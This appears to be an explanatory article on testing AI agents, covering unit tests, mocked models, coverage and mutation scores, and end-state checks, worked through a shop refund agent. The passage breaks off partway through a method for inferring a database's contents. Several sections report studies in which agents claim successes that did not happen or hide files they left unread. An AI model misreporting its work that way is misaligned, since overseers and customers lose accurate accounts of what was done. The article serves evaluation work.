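# Unit tests and custom metrics for AI agent actions: defining success and checking it automatically

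## What it means to test an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it call tools and act over several steps. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can edit files, change a database, pay out money or send an email. Its developers have to check that it does these things correctly, and check again whenever they rewrite its instructions, alter a tool or switch to a newer model. They can't keep reading every output by hand, so they write down what counts as success, turn that into tests, and run the tests automatically on each output. AI engineers usually call these tests "evals", though most of the ideas behind them come from ordinary software testing.

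### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the mechanism works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then either produces a message for the user or requests a tool call by giving the tool's name and arguments. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message and no further tool call. One request can involve hundreds of tool calls. The trace is the full, ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

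For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with five tools. `verify_identity` checks that the customer owns the account, `get_order` looks up an order, `check_policy` returns the shop's rules, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_message` writes to the customer. Under the shop's policy, the agent must check the customer's identity before any refund and may refund an order only after the item has come back. Two customers ask for refunds.

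| | Order | Where the item is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 310, $80 | Back at the shop | Check identity, refund $80, confirm it to the customer |
| Case B | 311, $80 | Still with the customer | Refuse the refund and explain why |

In a good run of case A, the model might request `get_order`, then `verify_identity`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. It could also read the policy first and look up the order later, because the policy specifies only what must be true before the model issues the refund.

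A test can cover all or part of such a run. The smallest piece is a single tool call, such as `issue_refund` for $80. Judging that call requires context, since an $80 refund is right for order 310 but wrong for order 311. Developers therefore often test one step in context. They give the model a prepared history, in which `get_order` has already shown that order 311 is still with the customer, and check only what the model requests next. A test can also cover one reply to the customer, or a short task from the first request to the closing message.

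*Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025) describes how LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and testing agents, tested four of its own agents. About half the test cases ran a single step. LangChain compares these to unit tests, the small tests that programmers write for one piece of code at a time, and argues that when an agent gets worse after a change, the fault often lies at one decision point. Stopping after one step also saves time and money. But a single-step test can start from a prepared history, so an agent that never looks up the order on its own can still pass a test that gives it the lookup result. In a longer test, a scripted second message from the customer no longer makes sense if the agent's first reply takes an unexpected turn. LangChain's developers handle this by checking the first reply and failing the test early if it doesn't fit the script.

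### Arrange, act, assert

A standard unit test has three parts: it arranges the things it needs, acts on them, and asserts what should now be true. The programmer Bill Wake named this pattern in 2001 and describes it in XP123's *3A*. In a simple example from Beck's *Test Driven Development* (2002), the test arranges a 7 and a 9, adds them, and checks that the result is 16. An assertion is a single condition that is either true or false. The most common kind, called `assertEqual` in Python's testing library, compares the actual result with an expected one.

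The same shape fits the refund agent, at least on paper:

```python
def test_case_a(self):
    # arrange: a test shop in which order 310 has come back
    shop = make_test_shop(order=310, price=80, returned=True)
    # act: let the agent handle the request
    run = run_agent(shop, "I'd like my money back for order 310.")
    # assert: compare the closing message with the expected one
    self.assertEqual(run.closing_message,
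                     "Your refund of $80 has been processed.")
```

The last line is the weak one. If the agent does everything right but its message reads "I've sent $80 back to your card," the test returns a false fail, a verdict of failure on work that is right. The test can also return a false pass, a verdict of success on work that is wrong. This happens when the agent never calls `issue_refund` but produces the expected sentence word for word. A false pass is worse because the customer doesn't get the $80 and nobody at the shop has a reason to look.

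Setting a language model's temperature to zero does not reliably prevent the false fails, because the model can still produce different text from run to run. Temperature governs how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always take the most likely one. But according to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the usual cause is the server, which processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts. A change in batch size can change how the server carries out the arithmetic, and the small differences sometimes change which word the model picks. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that computes the same result regardless of batch size, all 1,000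 completions were identical.

So someone who controls the server can get exact repetition, but that doesn't make comparing strings a good test. The next change to the prompt or the model would bring new wording, which might be just as good. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a smart-home agent that turns on the lights when a user remarks that it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the agent sometimes only offers to turn on the reading lamp. Both responses are plausible in conversation, but the second leaves the room dark. A test that compares strings would fail here, but it would also fail over a harmless rephrasing, so the developer learns very little from its failures.

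### The oracle problem

Wake recommends writing the assertion before the rest of the test, a habit he learned from Jim Newkirk. He starts by asking, "Suppose it worked; how would I be able to tell?" The answer is trivial for adding 7 and 9, but not for most software. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and traces the term to William Howden's work in 1978. The oracle problem is the challenge of obtaining such a procedure.

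Barr and colleagues put it formally. Let *a* be a test activity, meaning what the tester did to the system together with what the tester observed. Let *D*(*a*) be true when the oracle accepts it, and *G*(*a*) true when the behaviour really is correct. *G* stands for "ground truth", an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer and that, outside trivial cases, nobody has. Then:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts is correct, so there are no false passes.
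- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): the oracle accepts whatever is correct, so there are no false fails.

An oracle cannot in general be both. The `assertEqual` line above is neither, so it fits badly. Their definition of an observation includes the state of a database as well as the output on a screen, and database state matters a good deal for agents.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) treats the problem as especially acute for agents because their correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". A conventional test has one expected output for a given input, but a request to an agent has a range of acceptable responses, and what is acceptable may depend on who is asking and on what the agent did along the way. The assertion has to accept that range and still catch real failures.

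When no automatic oracle will do, Barr and colleagues note, the last source of the answer is a person who knows what the system is for. This is also true for agents, so part of the oracle problem is not technical. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a useful standard for a task, which is one test case with a starting state, a request and success criteria. Two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on it. Cases A and B meet the standard. A third case, in which a customer's item came back broken, would not, because the shop's policy doesn't cover damage and two members of staff could reasonably disagree. The shop has to decide what the right outcome is, because test code can't settle that. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) likewise warns against leaving such decisions to the technical team alone, and calls for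 people who know the business to define success for every step of the workflow.

### From comparing text to running code

Researchers working on code generation met the oracle problem early and found a way around much of it. They had mostly scored a generated program by its resemblance to a reference solution known to be correct, often using BLEU, which measures how closely one text matches another. But many different programs can correctly solve the same problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for testing functional correctness instead, by running the program and checking whether it does what it should.

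HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The model writes a function from the description, and the researchers run it against the tests in a sealed-off environment. The function counts as correct only if it passes every test, regardless of how it is written. The researchers' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

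The method is still in use, although the percentages are out of date. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, applies it to real bug reports. According to Anthropic, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking anything else. OpenAI's developer guide, *Evaluation best practices*, lists relying only on scores like BLEU among the mistakes to avoid.

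A developer can test a refund agent's action by looking at what it changed. This is the nearest equivalent to running code, because the agent doesn't leave behind a function to call with test inputs.

### What the agent reports and what it did

The end state is the condition of files, databases and other systems when an agent stops. Anthropic distinguishes it from the conversation with the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent's closing message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In case A, the shop cares about whether its records show a refund of $80 against order 310. In case B, the refund records should be unchanged, and the only visible output is the explanation to the customer.

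When a run fails, the agent's last message often contradicts the end state. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark. In 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed a success that had not happened. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases such as "has been processed", which is crude, though human labels on a sample of 200 agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, 3% of failures ended with a false claim of success. That check may well explain the lower share, but Advani cautions that one such setting cannot prove it.

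Sometimes the agent has been given bad information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submits a return at a web shop and receives a forged success response. The agent declares the job finished without opening the order to check its status. A developer who relied on either the agent's declaration or the tool's reply would wrongly conclude that the return had gone through.

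The end state also doesn't record everything that matters. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and then checked the traces to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap. The finished report looks the same whether or not the agent read every file, and only the trace shows what it skipped. Similarly, if the refund agent pays the right $80 on order 310 without calling `verify_identity`, it has broken the policy even though the customer's message and the refund record are both correct.

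### One's own agent and the public benchmark

A shop needs its own tests even though Tau2-bench has retail tasks, because a benchmark measures how models do on a fixed set of somebody else's tasks, under somebody else's rules. Hasan and colleagues distinguish this kind of evaluation from testing, the engineering work of verifying that one particular system behaves as intended and still does so after the next change. OpenAI draws a similar line between "frontier evals", which its researchers use to compare models across fields, and "contextual evals", which are specific to one organization's workflow. A high benchmark score is a reason to try a model, but it can't show that this shop's `get_order` tool marks an item as returned when the customer prints the label, or that a new sentence in the prompt has made the agent too generous. The shop's tests have to cover the model and harness working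 together, with the shop's own tools and policy, because that is what it ships.

Developers who agree on all this still differ over what a test should check, and four views recur in the literature. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) run ordinary unit tests on the program around the model and replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that gives scripted replies. Others judge the agent by the end state and accept any route to it. Huo and colleagues want assertions on the trace, so that a test can examine each step the agent takes. Some developers use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the output or the whole trace against written criteria.

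## First view: test the program around the model

Software engineers who hold this view point out that most of an agent is ordinary code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) traced which lines of code in ten large open-source agents depend on what the model returns. On average, only 22% of the executable lines do. The rest load settings, open connections and prepare the environment, and run the same way whatever the model writes.

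Developers can test even the 22% against exact expected results, as they would a payroll program. If the harness receives the same tool call twice, with the shop's records in the same condition, it should do the same thing both times. The tests take milliseconds and need no model, so developers can run them on every change. By comparison, Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 verdicts from a top reasoning model.

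Harnesses also contain faults that a better model would not fix. The harness of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. In Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, Xiong and colleagues found that the code for removing secrets from the saved history missed any secret in a list inside another list. The model did not cause the fault, and a user would have seen a finished task.

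Testing the parts separately also makes failures easier to explain. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, give the example of an agent that fails to book a flight and a hotel. Tests of the individual parts can help show whether, for example, the agent had the wrong credentials or the flight was full.

### Tools first, then a scripted model

The first step is to test each tool alone, without the model or the harness. For `issue_refund`, the developer checks that a request for $80 on order 310 creates one refund record of $80. The tool should reject an order number that doesn't exist, a negative amount, and a second refund on the same order. Developers often run one test function on a list of such inputs, which is called parameterized testing. Hasan and colleagues found it in 26% to 29% of the agent tests they examined, compared with 9% in an earlier study of ordinary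 software. Kohl and colleagues suggest similar tests for other parts, such as trying to read another user's stored memory or sending the knowledge base an empty query.

The next step is to test the harness with a mock in place of the model. The mock has the same interface as the real model, so the harness runs unchanged while the developer controls every reply. In the test below, the mocked model requests the refund from case B, which the harness must refuse:

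```python
def test_no_refund_before_return(self):
    # arrange: order 311 is still with the customer
    shop = make_test_shop(order=311, price=80, returned=False)
    # arrange: a mocked model that requests the refund anyway
    model = ScriptedModel([
        tool_call("verify_identity", order=311),
        tool_call("issue_refund", order=311, amount=80),
        message("I'm sorry, I can't refund this order yet."),
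    ])
    # act: the real harness handles the scripted replies
    run = run_agent(shop, "Please refund order 311.", model=model)
    # assert: no money moved, and the model received the reason
    self.assertEqual(shop.refunds, [])
    self.assertIn("not returned", run.tool_results[-1])
```

Only the model is fake. The harness and tools are real and work on a test copy of the shop's records. The script calls `verify_identity` first so that a missing identity check can't be the reason for the refusal. It needs a third reply because the harness queries the model again after refusing the refund. The last assertion matters because a real model would need the reason to explain the refusal to the customer. The developer should also write a second test for order 310, in which the refund goes through, because otherwise a harness that blocks every refund would pass.

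The test assumes that the shop enforces its return rule in code. If the rule is only in the prompt, the test fails, and the developer learns that one bad reply from the model is enough to make the shop pay out $80.

The same method covers replies that make no sense. Xiong and colleagues print a short harness loop as an illustration. It looks up the requested tool by name, reads the arguments as JSON (a standard text format for data) and calls the tool. Nothing in the loop catches an error at any of these steps, so a single misspelt tool name would end the agent's turn with a crash. With a scripted model, a developer can produce such cases at will:

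| What the test arranges | What the harness should do | What the test asserts |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests `issue_refund` with the amount "eighty" | Reject the arguments and report the error to the model | No refund; the error mentions the amount |
| The model requests `refund_order`, which doesn't exist | Report that there is no such tool and carry on | No refund; the run continues |
| The payment service times out once during a valid refund | Try again without paying twice | Exactly one refund of $80 |

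The test for the timeout case should assert how many times the program called the payment service. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written mocks, gives a similar example. A mocked bank times out on the first call and approves the second. The correct program then stops, but the faulty one stays in its loop and calls the bank a third time. Both report success, so a test that checks only the reported result passes both. A test catches the fault only if it asserts that the program called the bank exactly twice. In a refund agent, the extra call could send the customer another $80.

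Kohl and colleagues arrange these tests as a pyramid. The base has many tests of single components, which need little time or computing power. The middle has tests of how the components interact, and the top has a few tests of the whole agent. A failure at one level stops the sequence, so the more demanding tests run only after the lighter ones pass. For a prototype that answers drivers' questions about their cars, they report that their tests ran 96% of the code. They observed faster diagnosis and earlier detection of faults, but they did not compare teams that work this way with teams that don't.

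### How strict an assertion should be

Assertions differ in how narrowly they fix the right answer. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, sort them into four kinds. Applied to the $80 refund on order 310, they look like this:

| Kind | Example | A wrong refund that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity: something exists or has the right type | `refund is not None` | $800 on order 311 |
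| Property: the result has some feature | `refund.order in customer_orders` | $800 on order 310 |
| Relational: the result lies within bounds | `0 < refund.amount <= 80` | $8 on order 310 |
| Exact: the result equals the expected one | `shop.refunds == [(310, 80)]` | None |

A stricter assertion is sometimes worse. An exact comparison suits the refund record but produces false fails on a closing message, as the first test of case A showed. Mocking the model avoids much of this problem. Because the developer wrote the replies, the harness has only one correct response to many of them, so exact assertions become practical again.

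Two common patterns appear across these kinds. One is the membership test, which passes if the output contains a given item, as the search for "not returned" does above. It still works when the surrounding text changes, but it can accept wrong output. A search for "refund" in the closing message would also accept "I can't give you a refund." Hasan and colleagues reproduce a real test that instructs an agent to call a tool twice at the same time, then checks only that the word "error" is absent from the reply, so an agent that called no tool and answered "success" would pass.

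A negative test, such as the one for order 311, supplies something wrong and checks that the program fails in the right way. Hasan and colleagues found negative tests in 27% of the sampled tests for agent frameworks, the libraries that developers build agents with, and in 23% of those for finished applications, compared with the figure of about 8% they cite for ordinary software. Membership tests appear in 16% of the framework tests and 22% of the application tests, compared with about 14% for ordinary software. They interpret the popularity of both patterns as an adaptation to unpredictable model output. That explanation fits membership tests better, since a negative test can be as strict as any other.

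Coding agents now write tests too, and those tests need review. Chen, Peng and their co-authors examined test files that five models created while fixing bugs in existing software. More than half of the assertions were exact and fewer than 10% were relational. But the files contained far more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 5 assertions and 20 print statements on the bugs it fixed. The agents wrote these files for their own use, and a printed value can help an agent understand a program. But printing a value can't make a test fail, so it is no use in a test that runs unattended.

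### What developers test now

Agent developers already put most of their testing effort into ordinary code. Hasan and colleagues collected tests from 39 frameworks and 439 applications and classified a sample of 759 by hand. Their summary reports that predictable parts such as tools and workflows receive over 70% of the effort, the model-driven plan receives less than 5%, and prompts appear in about 1% of tests. The detailed counts differ slightly. Tools and data handling are the largest group, with 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests. With workflows, logs and outputs, and limits such as guardrails and timeouts included, the shares rise to 65% and 76%. Tests aimed at the model itself make up about 5% of both samples, compared with 24% to 30% of the testing effort in older machine-learning software.

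Big projects dominate these figures because the ten largest applications held about 70% of application tests, and the sample followed those proportions. The 1% figure for prompts also represents only a handful of tests in each sample. Even so, the imbalance is too large to be explained by sampling chance.

Supporters of the first view consider this a sensible use of limited time, because developers are testing what they can control and observe. Hasan and colleagues partly agree, calling the pattern "rational but incomplete". They worry that developers neglect prompts, because a model update can change how an agent responds to the same prompt, as in their smart-home example.

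Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, looked at whole projects instead of single tests. Of 157 popular open-source agents, 87% had conventional tests and 61% had tests related to security or safety. Only eight projects (5%) tested for attacks such as prompt injection, in which hostile text in a web page or file steers the agent. These counts show that tests exist, but a project can test for a danger and still miss it. Dai and colleagues list Browser Use among the projects that test whether the program filters out sensitive values, yet Xiong and colleagues found secrets leaking into its saved history.

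In 152 of the 157 projects, they also found that several routes led to the same action and that a control on one route might not cover the others. Suppose the refund agent's harness enforces the return rule, but the shop's staff also have a script that calls `issue_refund` directly. The test for order 311 passes, but the script can still refund an item that was never returned. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching controls to the protected action itself, which here means putting the rule inside `issue_refund`. They also recommend a test for each such action that fails if someone removes the control.

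### How much the tests reach and how much they catch

Counting tests doesn't show how thoroughly they work, so software engineers use two other measures:

- Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run. Line coverage counts lines. Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, so the rule "if the item is not back, refuse" needs one test in which the item is back and one in which it isn't.
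- The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch. A tool makes many small changes to the program, such as deleting the "not" in that rule. The tests catch a fault if at least one of them passes on the original program and fails on the changed one.

A test suite can have high coverage and a low mutation score. Suppose a test runs the whole refund request for order 311 but asserts only that the agent replied. It covers the line with the return rule, but it passes with or without the "not" in that line. The test shown earlier would fail on the altered harness, because that harness would pay the refund.

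Xiong and colleagues applied both measures to their ten agents and paid special attention to model-dependent code, which consists of every statement in the harness that depends, directly or through other statements, on a statement that calls the model. A statement can depend on the model through data, as when it uses the amount in a tool call, or through control, as when the model's reply determines whether it runs.

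| Agent | All lines covered | Model-dependent lines covered | Planted faults caught in model-dependent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 72% | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 57% | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| GPT Researcher | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 21% | 5% | 4% |
| Average of all ten | 49% | 44% | 34% |

In eight of the ten agents, the tests covered a smaller share of the model-dependent lines than of the program as a whole. About 38% of the planted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but the tests still passed, which suggests missing or weak assertions.

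Some of the largest gaps in testing are in cases that are easy to set up with a scripted model. Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decisions in the model-dependent code and found that the tests tried every outcome for only 26% of them. The share was 18% for decisions about recovering from errors, such as a payment service failure, 38% for handling tool calls, and 50% for checks that enforce a policy, such as a rule that blocks a refund. The policy figure is based on only 30 decisions.

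They also built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write the missing tests. Its main addition is guidance on what they call contracts, the requirements that one part of a harness places on another. For instance, a tool result must match the call that produced it, and a tool call must include every field that the next function reads. HarnessTester gives the model general rules about contracts and lets it look up the relevant definitions in the agent's code. Kimi Code's developers had done something similar by hand, writing shared helpers that build valid model replies for many situations. Xiong and colleagues link Kimi Code's high scores to these helpers.

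The first trial used 250 bugs that developers had already fixed. Each test generator received the location of the faulty code but no description of the bug. HarnessTester exposed 43 of the bugs, at a cost of $1.80 each, and missed the other 207. The best existing generators exposed 2. Without the guidance on contracts, HarnessTester exposed 15.

Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on current releases and found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers confirmed 69 of the new bugs. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived repository no longer accepted reports. The search cost about $82 in model fees. These results are the best evidence for the first view, because cheap tests with scripted replies found real faults in widely used agents.

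### Mocks that don't match the real thing

Tests with mocks are unreliable if the mocks don't behave like the real tools. Suppose the real `get_order` returns the date an item came back, but the mock returns "yes". The harness could pass every test and then fail on the first real order. HarnessTester made similar mistakes. One of its false alarms came from a test that left a required field out of a tool call and expected a fallback that the program was never supposed to provide.

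Tests can also overuse mocks. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test in which every component is a mock shows almost nothing about how the real components work together. Hasan and colleagues reproduce a test that sets up a mocked connection to raise an error, calls the mock directly, and asserts that the error occurred. None of the project's own code runs between the setup and the assertion, so the test would pass even if the agent handled lost connections badly.

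Coding agents may make both problems more common. Ning and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.2 million code changes, which found that coding agents added mocks more often than human developers did. They also removed the mocks from 165 working sets of tests and had six language models and three coding agents write new ones. They checked whether the tests ran, whether the new mocks behaved like the originals, and whether the tests still caught faults in how the program used its dependencies. The coding agents produced runnable Java tests far more often than the models did alone, but their mocks were not more faithful and their tests did not catch more faults. More working time helped the agents get tests to run, up to a point, but did not make their mocks more faithful.

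This is likely because an agent can see and fix a test that crashes, but nothing alerts it to a mock that returns the wrong kind of value. A developer reviewing machine-written tests therefore can't take a passing result as evidence that the mocks are right. The mocked replies have to match what the real tools return, and the developer can copy them from recorded runs.

### What a mocked model cannot show

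In the test for order 311, the developer scripted the mocked model to request a refund. The test shows that the harness blocks the request. It doesn't show whether a real model would make that request, or whether it would do the right thing in case A. If someone adds a sentence to the prompt that makes the model refuse every refund, the customer with order 310 gets nothing. Every test with a mocked model still passes, because those tests never run a real model on the new prompt. For the same reason, they can't check the closing message. After a blocked refund, a real model might still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

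Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that the harness limits the damage. If the return rule is in code, the program blocks a refund on order 311 even when the model chooses to issue one. But this works only for rules that a program can check, and it doesn't help a customer who should have received a refund and didn't.

Kohl and colleagues script only part of the conversation in one test of their assistant for drivers. Scripted replies cover a diagnosis of the car, and the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test then checks that the agent looks up appointments and books one. It also lists "install winter tires" as the expected reason for the booking. If the comparison is exact, a model that wrote "winter tire installation" would fail, although the booking would be just as good.

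To test the prompt itself, Hasan and colleagues propose prompt regression tests. Developers keep a set of important prompts, each with a description of what a good response should convey, and run them automatically against every new version of the model. For the refund agent, the set might contain the requests from cases A and B, along with customers who give the wrong order number or ask for more than they paid. The shop would run the set after every edit to the prompt, and would also need to run it on a schedule to catch unannounced updates to the model. A few projects already do something close to this. Dai and colleagues describe tests in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

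Hasan and colleagues did not measure how well prompt regression tests work, and these tests lack some of the first view's advantages. Each one requires a model call, and a single result is less informative because the real model's output varies. The developer also needs a check that accepts every good response, which for case A could be based on the shop's refund records.

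## Second view: judge the agent by the state it leaves behind

The shop's refund records don't depend on the route the agent took. In case A, the agent can call `get_order`, `verify_identity` and `check_policy` in any of six sequences before it issues the refund, and it might call `get_order` twice. All of these runs leave the same record, a refund of $80 against order 310. One assertion about that record covers them all, whereas a test of the exact sequence would have to list every acceptable sequence or it would fail some correct runs.

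Anthropic's engineers recommend that developers usually grade what an agent produced. Anthropic considers checking for particular tool calls in a particular order too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. Supporters of this view also distrust what agents report, since many of the failed runs in Advani's study ended with a claim of success.

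### Tests on generated code

For a coding agent, the end state is the changed code, and the usual check is to run two groups of tests on it. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass on the agent's version. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug in `issue_refund`, which accepts negative amounts:

| Test | Original code | Correct fix | "Fix" that rejects every refund |
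|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass: the tool rejects a refund of −$80 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Pass-to-pass: a refund of $80 on order 310 creates one record | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first test alone would accept the code in the last column, which leaves the shop unable to refund anyone, and the second alone would accept the original buggy code. Developers usually hide both groups from the agent so that it can't write code that handles only the tested inputs.

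Hiding the tests is unfair to the agent if they check a requirement that the task doesn't state. Anthropic describes an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks. If a task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests look for it at a specific path, a good script saved in another folder fails.

*CodeMidas* (2026), which describes a way to build coding tasks from existing software, includes a procedure for avoiding this. One agent turns each requirement in the task statement into test inputs, runs them on a reference copy of the software and records the results. The tests require a specific answer only where the statement determines it, and otherwise check just the stated part, such as the type of an error and not its wording. An agent then reviews every assertion for requirements that the statement doesn't support, and reruns the revised tests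 on the reference solution. The rerun catches tests that the reference solution now fails, but only the review can catch tests that would reject other correct solutions.

### Comparing databases

Tau-bench, a benchmark made by the company Sierra, applies the same idea to customer service. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent has tools that read and change a database. Each task comes with a reference sequence of actions. When the conversation ends, the test runner compares the agent's final database with the one produced by replaying the reference actions on a clean copy. The agent doesn't have to copy those actions, because they are used only to compute the correct final state. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) reuses 18 of the retail tasks and grades them the same way.

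Each run must also start from a clean copy. If a refund on order 310 were left over from an earlier run, an agent that did nothing could pass case A.

The simulated customer can spoil the end state through no fault of the agent, for example by giving the wrong order number. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the paper on tau-bench's successor, reports that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of the retail conversations checked, and critical errors in 12%. In the paper's new telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode, and what the customer can do depends on the state of a simulated phone. The customer made errors in 16% of the telecom conversations checked, and critical errors in 6%.

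The telecom tasks also replace the full reference database with assertions about particular conditions. Each small problem has three sets of functions:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for example by turning on airplane mode.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it.
- Assertion functions test the end state, for example by checking that the phone has service.

A program combines these small problems into 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. For each task, Barres and colleagues check that the assertions hold after all the solution steps and that the task remains unsolved until the last step. The second check exposes assertions so weak that they pass even when a step is missing. It is much like running a fail-to-pass test on the original code to confirm that it fails.

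### Files, settings and screens

Some agents operate ordinary software through the screen, with a mouse and keyboard. Tests for them use scripts to check what has changed. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that checks the page the agent reached and, for tasks that change data, the records behind the website. OSWorld extends this to a whole computer, with scripts that read files, application settings, databases and properties of items on the screen.

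Some programs make their state hard to read from outside. *StatePortal* (2026) introduces a benchmark of ten applications, mostly games. The agent must construct a saved state that the running software can restore. Six of the applications draw everything as one image, with no list of buttons and text for a script to read. A run passes only if a check of the program's internal state and a check of a screenshot both succeed.

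### Three ways to compare an end state

Once the test runner has the end state, the developer must decide how closely it has to match the reference. Let *R* be the set of changes that the reference solution makes, *A* the changes that the agent made, and *F* the changes that the shop forbids. Three rules are possible:

1. The end state equals the reference: *A* = *R*.
2. The required changes are included: *R* ⊆ *A*.
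3. The required changes are included and no forbidden change occurs: *R* ⊆ *A* and *A* ∩ *F* = ∅.

In case A, *R* contains one change, the $80 refund on order 310. Suppose one agent makes that refund and also refunds order 311, which the customer still has. Another agent makes the same $80 refund and uses an optional field in `issue_refund` to add a harmless note to the order, "Item received in good condition".

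| What the agent did | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded 310 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunded 310 and 311 | Fail | **False pass** | Fail |
| Refunded 310 and added a note | **False fail** | Pass | Pass |

The strict rule rejects the note because the reference solution doesn't include one. Tau-bench can use strict comparison because its customer instructions are written to allow only one solution, and because the agent has few ways to change anything. The retail agent has seven tools that write to the database. A real shop's agent may have more freedom, and its test runner would also have to ignore values that differ on every run, such as the time of a refund or its randomly generated number.

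The second rule allows the note but also the $80 paid out on order 311. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates training tasks for agents, uses this rule for its database check. The check compares changes instead of whole databases, and matches records by content so that random identifiers don't matter. The rule is meant to permit additional valid operations, but the formula also accepts invalid ones. *AgentSkiller* also checks the tool calls and uses a judge to look for policy violations, so the full method might still catch the refund on order 311, but a developer who borrowed only the database check would miss it.

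The third rule gives the right verdict on all three runs. In Python, the comparison might look like this:

```python
from collections import Counter

required = Counter([("refund", 310, 80)])

def verdicts(before, after):
    made = Counter(after) - Counter(before)  # records the agent added
    extra = made - required                  # additions beyond the required one
    rule_1 = made == required
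    rule_2 = required <= made
    rule_3 = rule_2 and not any(r[0] == "refund" for r in extra)
    return rule_1, rule_2, rule_3
```

The code uses `Counter`, which counts the copies of each record. If the developer had removed the identifiers from two $80 refunds on order 310, an ordinary set would merge them into one, and an agent that paid the customer twice would pass even the strict rule. The code lists only the records that the agent added, and a full version would also list those it deleted or changed.

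The third rule catches only the changes on its list of forbidden ones. The code above forbids extra refunds, so it would pass an agent that refunded order 310 and also overwrote the customer's address. The developer could instead list the permitted extras, such as notes, and forbid everything else. That would catch the address change, but it would also produce a false fail whenever an agent made a harmless unlisted change. For an agent that pays out money, the longer list of permitted changes is probably worth the trouble, since a false pass costs the shop more than a false fail.

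### When there is no database to inspect

These checks require a test copy of the system for the agent to change, and building one can take a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a benchmark with a simulated world of apps, which took about 100,000 lines of code, 1,800 unit tests and 14 months to build. At PayPal, Chuang and colleagues tried to check the end state without a database by having a language model infer what the database would contain. They call this inferred state a proxy state.

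For the refund agent, the method would work as follows:

1. The developer writes a scenario with the customer's goal, the starting facts (order 310 cost $80 and has come back) and the expected end state (one refund of $80).
2. One model plays the customer and others play the tools, using only the facts in the scenario and the current proxy state.
3. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the trace so far and updates the proxy state. A lookup changes nothing. A call to `issue_refund` adds a refund only if the tool's reply reports success.
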